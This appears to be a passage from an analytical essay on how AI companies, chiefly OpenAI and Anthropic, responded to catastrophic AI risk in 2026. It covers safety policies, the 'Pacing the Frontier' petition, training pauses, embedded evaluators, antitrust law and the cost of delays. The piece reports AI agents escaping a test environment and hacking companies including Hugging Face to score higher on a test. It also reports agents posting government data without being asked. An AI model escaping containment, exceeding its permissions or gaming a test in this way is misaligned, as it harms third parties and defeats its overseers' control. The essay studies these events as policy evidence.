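None of this shows whether such a government would knowingly risk human extinction. American officials have accepted imperfect alignment without saying how much risk that involves, and their president has dismissed the worst dangers. No leader has yet publicly expressed fear of both defeat and human extinction from AI, so we don't know what a state would do in that position.

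## How AI companies have acted on the risks they describe

Several leaders of AI companies say they believe runaway AI is a danger, while Trump dismisses it, so their conduct is better evidence than his of how much risk people knowingly accept. OpenAI and Anthropic have put many of their safety promises in writing, and some of those promises depend on what rivals do.

### Safety policies with an eye on rivals

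OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

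The clause makes sense for some kinds of misuse. A criminal who can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model gains little from a second model that is no better, so OpenAI would add little risk by relaxing its safeguards. But the framework also covers AI's ability to improve itself, where the reasoning is weaker. Each company that might lose control of a system creates a separate danger, so weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add to the total risk.

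Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version lists the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do, and separately a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

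The condition that a company delay only if it is clearly ahead has some logic, because a delay by the leader is more useful than one by a follower. But when executives at three companies call the race neck and neck, each company can easily avoid delaying by saying that it isn't clearly ahead.

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems without human help. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "we expect that we would" slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Those developers would have to include well-funded labs in several countries, according to Fortune (2026).

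Offering to pause if rivals do the same costs a company little. Suppose a six-month pause would cost it $30 billion, and there is a 5% chance that its rivals will agree to a pause that everybody can verify. The offer then has an expected cost of $1.5 billion. The cost is probably lower, because a company loses fewer customers when its competitors have paused too.

### From the July letter to the November essay

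In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single lab from slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, Fortune (2026) reports. Nearly half of those who had signed by 28 July worked at Anthropic. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed.

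A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They hacked into at least two companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to score higher on a test of their hacking skills. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and that the company had helped write the petition. One signer, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the atomic bomb project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

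*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Altman had told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The next day, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, when it was helping to build its successors, and because he feared that agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

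Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thought even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

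Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and repeated his belief that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026). His reply did not commit xAI to anything. Sam Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Trump rejected a slowdown.

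On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. Hours later OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

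In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly they could use new models to build better ones, and let the government block models that became too capable for their safeguards. On the same day, in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of humanity's future, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. But they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the post.

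OpenAI's researchers can tell from the second statement what to do next week. The first statement would stop them only if somebody decided that a particular system surrendered human control, and Altman and Brockman could sincerely believe that their own systems never would.

### What the companies have done themselves

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to do alone | Admit embedded evaluators; wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Admit embedded evaluators |
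| Asked of others | Safety laws; agreed limits on speed; international coordination | Shared limits on superintelligence; a federal safety framework |
| Steps taken by November | Gave the evaluator METR access; delayed the next model's training; paused general release of new advanced models | Paused training in July and September; delayed a launch; put off selling shares to the public |

Anthropic has done more than its September promise required. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company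 is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

OpenAI's two training pauses both followed incidents, which suggests the company won't tolerate a danger it has just seen. Anthropic's delay didn't follow a specific incident, so it is better evidence of caution about future dangers. However, Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic had also had incidents like the Hugging Face attack, though less severe. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-6 Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards. That delay seems to have lasted only days, since by 11 September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan.

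Some other delays were not voluntary. Fortune notes that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June and made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the company's pause in general releases as a way to let safety measures catch up. The pause reduces the chance that customers misuse a new model, but it does less to prevent loss of control, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. If they are right, delaying releases leaves much of the danger in place.

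### What the evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators could check whether a company's internal systems are safe. In October Anthropic began giving METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. It was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it financially.

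METR published its first findings under the new arrangement in November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, though the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on the removed evidence, so the public learned more than it would have from Anthropic alone.

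Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to AI companies to restrain one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. The evaluators make it harder for Anthropic to hide a broken promise, but they can't stop it from breaking one.

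### Whether one lab can slow down alone

The companies' main excuse for not slowing down further is that a lab that slowed down alone would achieve little. Felstead reports that Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". Anthropic also warned that everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

The benefit of a pause depends on its length and on the lab's lead. Suppose a lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival, and only the first superintelligent system matters. The lab's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each month of extra safety work lowers that chance by one percentage point. The rival is less careful, so its system has a 30% chance of causing one.

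| Leader's pause | Who finishes first | How much later the first system arrives | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | No later | 20% |
| Six weeks | Leader | Six weeks | 18.5% |
| Six months | Rival | Two months | 30% |

A short pause lowers the risk, but a long one lets a more dangerous rival take the lead. If the rival were as careful as the leader, however, the six-month pause would leave the risk at 20% and give everyone two more months to prepare. Anthropic's objection is therefore strongest when the pause is long and the lab pausing really is safer than its rivals, as each lab tends to believe it is.

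The objection is weaker still for a lab that is behind. Its pause wouldn't delay the first system, but would give the leader less reason to hurry. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. In Li Gan's model, one company slowing down alone cut the total risk from 75% to 57%, even though its rivals responded only partly.

The leading labs' real positions are hard to measure, so an executive can't be sure that a six-week pause is short enough to keep a lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the gap often looks smaller in Epoch AI's scores. Anthropic could therefore lose first place if it delayed by six weeks.

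Felstead notes that when an open letter in 2023 asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, none did. By the end of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed training without an agreement. When Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI followed within four days. This is some support for Amodei's belief that one company's good example can influence others, though admitting evaluators is easier to copy than stopping training.

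### Whether antitrust law forbids an agreement

If labs can't do enough alone, they could agree to slow down together, but that could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons for them. One of these is an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause looks very much like that.

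A company could lose even if the court considered its reasons. American engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never did business with them. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years in court and damages of three times the proven harm.

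*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four ways to organise a pause. In each, a developer stops work on a model that turns out to have dangerous capabilities. In Felstead's assessment, the legal risk differs greatly among the four.

| Version | Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low |
| Collective agreement | Developers commit to one another | High |
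| Shared auditor | An auditor tests every developer's models under separate contracts | In between |
| Legal duty | The law requires a pause | Largely disappears |

Rival companies will trust an agreement to pause more if everyone has made firm commitments, inspectors can verify them and cheats face penalties. But those features would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had agreed to restrict output.

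Antitrust law is a real obstacle to coordination between AI companies, but a narrower one than executives sometimes imply. It doesn't prevent a lab from delaying its own training, admitting inspectors or asking Congress for a law. Altman said that OpenAI needed no antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. Amodei said only that some forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust action could also deter labs from less ambitious cooperation, such as testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly help.

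Companies can also reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it currently intends to challenge it. A lab that wanted a joint pause could draft an agreement with its rivals' lawyers and submit it. The department might refuse to approve it, especially under a president who opposes a slowdown, but the labs could then show Congress a specific obstacle.

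A more basic difficulty, according to Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), is that nobody has settled what pacing would involve. A company can easily support the idea and then object to every way of carrying it out. A cap on computing power, a waiting period and a ban on models above some level of capability would each hurt different companies, so their shared support for pacing is little evidence of which rules they would accept.

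### What the delays have cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for a company in such a close race. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

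Investors, who would bear any loss from the delay, did not seem to expect a large one. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A single day's price also reflects other news, and some investors may value a careful company.

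OpenAI may have given up more by delaying its own share sale, which it said it was doing while it continued its safety work, but it can still sell shares later, perhaps at a better price. The financial cost of its pauses in training is also hard to estimate, because a lab that stops training can use the computing power to serve customers, and OpenAI had too little for its customers in September.

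The delays may also do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026) estimates the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan also used. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive.

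| Step | Lifland: AI fully automates AI research | Lifland: AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, adopted by Anthropic | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (60–90 days) | 126 days later |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model, but researchers can keep using the previous model during these periods, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year.

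These figures are medians from a very uncertain model, and the two estimates are not independent. They also measure only time, but the delay could reduce the danger without holding back capabilities if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal.

METR's finding gives another way to judge the scale of the delay. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as last year, it could stop all progress for six weeks, which it has not done, and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in twelve months as it made last year.

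How much time Anthropic gave up matters for judging its appetite for risk. In Gan's model, a racing company refuses to wait a month unless the delay removes about 8.3% of the hazard. If Anthropic really gave up six weeks, it acted as though the extra safety work removed about 12%, or else it cared less about winning than the companies in the model do. If it gave up only two or three days, the work had to remove only about 0.7%. A six-week delay would be strong evidence of caution, but almost any company might accept a delay of a few days.

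### Two ways to read the record

On one reading, AI companies want to take less risk than competition allows. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days when acting alone. If he means what he recommends, the difference roughly measures how much safety is lost to competition. OpenAI's support for a slowdown also fits this reading, because many people thought Anthropic had pulled ahead of it by May 2026. A slowdown protects the leader's position, so a company that is trying to catch up gives up more by agreeing to one.

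This reading could be true even if the companies are selfish, since even the profit-seeking companies in Gan's model would prefer a common rule that slowed them all down.

Others think the appeals are easy to make and that the companies' conduct shows how much risk they are really willing to accept. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, making a profit and preparing to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June appeal came days after it had reportedly filed for that sale. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw the June warning as a business strategy to attract regulation while Anthropic kept racing. Mowshowitz instead argues that when Anthropic races in order to raise the industry's standards, it encourages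 other companies to race as well.

The timing of the warnings is weak evidence, because any warning from a company that is always raising money will seem conveniently timed. Anthropic's weakening of its scaling policy is better evidence for the sceptics. In February the company withdrew a promise that could have forced it to stop, and most of what it has offered since is small or depends on what others do.

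Anthropic decided to delay training without any specific incident prompting it, which doesn't fit the strongest sceptical reading, that the companies will give up nothing for safety. But a company can want less risk and still accept a great deal of it. Amodei has put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10% to 25%, and the longest voluntary delay his company has announced is six weeks. Even if Anthropic would gladly slow down alongside its competitors, it has chosen to keep racing them. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

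Further appeals for a common rule can't show whether a company is selfish or conscientious, because either kind would make them. A lab would give better evidence by stating in advance which test result would make it stop training, and then stopping when it got that result. It would also be hard to dismiss a lab as a leader protecting its position if it kept to its waiting period after losing first place, or supported a bill after learning that the bill would hurt it more than its rivals. The sceptics would have the better case if a lab shortened its delays whenever a competitor released a better model, or praised pacing in general but opposed each specific limit.

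Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January 2027 and says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't good enough. That commitment may be tested if a rival releases a much stronger model before pretraining begins, because Anthropic would then have to decide whether to keep waiting.
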